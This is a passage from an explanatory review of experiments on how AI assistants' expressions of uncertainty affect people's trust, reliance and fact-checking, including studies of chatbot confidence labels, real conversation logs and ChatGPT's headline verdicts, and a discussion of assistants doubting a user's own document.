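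The researchers also estimated how often a confident answer would mislead someone. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying these figures by the reliance rates gives a risk of about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. This had to be true in their experiment because it hid the answers, but Kim's participants accepted wrong answers less often than right ones.

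In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, people played the word game Codenames with an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results on every measure, including trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the AI was. If moderate hedging makes people trust an inaccurate AI more, a developer who chooses hedges by how much users like them could encourage misplaced trust.

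In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each person saw either a confidence label or percentage, information about sources, wording that expressed confidence, or none of these. The indicators only slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Medical answers made people sceptical whichever indicator they saw.

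It is reasonable for a hedge to stop mattering once the reader knows the truth. The experiment gives little support to the idea that a low-confidence warning makes a wrong answer easier to forgive, though several of the eight users interviewed earlier had expected it to.

The interviews also suggest that adding a percentage may not be enough. Some users took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with medical questions, several participants complained that they did not know how the system had arrived at its certainty. This is another reason for an assistant to state exactly what a percentage refers to.

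People may also understand how accurate an AI is without using that knowledge. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations of "over 21" or "under 21" from an AI, and some also got information about its accuracy. This information led them to consider an "over 21" recommendation 5.8 percentage points more likely to be accurate, a change in the right direction. But they changed their own estimates in response to the AI about as much as participants without the information did. Researchers who only ask whether readers understood a hedge could therefore overestimate its effect on decisions.

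### Hedges in real conversations

People may pay more attention to hedges in an experiment than in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined real conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. A language model classified the user's message as accepting the reply, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

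Users checked or challenged 29% of the replies that contained something checkable. Hedges made little difference. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after a hedged reply than after a comparable unhedged one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. So if 100 users checked an unhedged reply for every 700 who accepted it, about 110 per 700 would check a hedged one. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedged replies were followed by 8% more checking but 14% less challenging.

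Replies that suggested checking the evidence were more strongly linked to what users did next. After these replies, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24% higher. This might be a reason for an assistant to recommend a specific check, such as a call to the plant's union, instead of only expressing doubt.

These results don't prove that the wording caused the behaviour. Assistants may hedge more on questions that users would have checked anyway, which would make hedges look more effective than they are. But a user who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it, which could hide part of the effect. Biswas and Lin also did not separate an assistant's doubts about its own answer from its doubts about a user's document.

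Hedges may also be too common to attract much attention. Using word lists, the researchers found signs of uncertainty in 62% of Grok's replies, and few users would want to check that many.

The same person can also respond differently to warnings on different topics. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about faulty equipment. The chatbot assigned probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% to four possible faults, and a separate warning called these figures speculative and too precise. The participant then asked whether the chatbot was guessing, and it replied that it had not measured the probabilities. But in another conversation, the same participant kept asking for financial guidance despite the warnings. This is only one person, but the equipment warning had identified a specific problem to ask about.

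### When the AI doubts the reader's evidence

There seems to be no published experiment in which people supplied a document and an assistant expressed doubt about it. The nearest is probably DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, in which ChatGPT judged news headlines that the researchers had chosen. The participants were 2,159 Americans, some of whom said whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Everybody saw the same 40 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT's verdicts were:

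| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although ChatGPT had correctly identified 18 of the 20 false ones. Fact-checks written by humans improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it was 9 points higher than among people who saw no verdict.

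The unsure replies often contained "It is possible that", followed by an admission that ChatGPT had no information. Many people read "possible" as about 50%, so the phrase could easily raise their belief in a headline that had seemed unlikely. An assistant that tells the job-seeker "It is possible that the plant is closing, but I can't confirm it" could have the same effect.

A more rational explanation is also possible. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and only 2 false ones, so its uncertainty was evidence that a headline was true, with a likelihood ratio of 6.5. Readers who noticed how readily it called headlines false might reasonably have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. If they did, their belief in the 13 true headlines should also have risen, but DeVerna and colleagues found no significant rise. The 9-point effect was also measured on only two headlines,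 and the true effect could plausibly be as small as 2 points. This is too little evidence to conclude that expressing doubt about a document usually makes people believe it.

The experiments on self-doubt are not a good guide to this case either. When an AI hedges its own answer, relying on it less usually makes the reader more careful. Kim's participants became more careful when they read "I'm not sure, but." But if the assistant tells the job-seeker, "I'm not sure, but this memo looks fake," the hedge weakens the warning. A job-seeker who relies less on the assistant may then trust the memo more, and so be less careful.

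The reader also has a different task. Somebody who doubts Marvin's answer about a capital city can look up the capital, but a job-seeker who doubts the memo has no way to look up whether the plant will close and still has to decide how much the memo should change their estimate. None of the experiments on self-doubt asked people to do anything like this.

Finally, the job-seeker may take doubt about their own memo as criticism and defend the memo. Nobody in these experiments had a reason to defend Marvin's geography or the researchers' headlines. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same memo and the same reply. Half the participants would choose the memo from several documents, and the other half would be told that a search tool had found it. If only those who chose the memo resisted the assistant's doubts, feeling criticised would be a likely reason.
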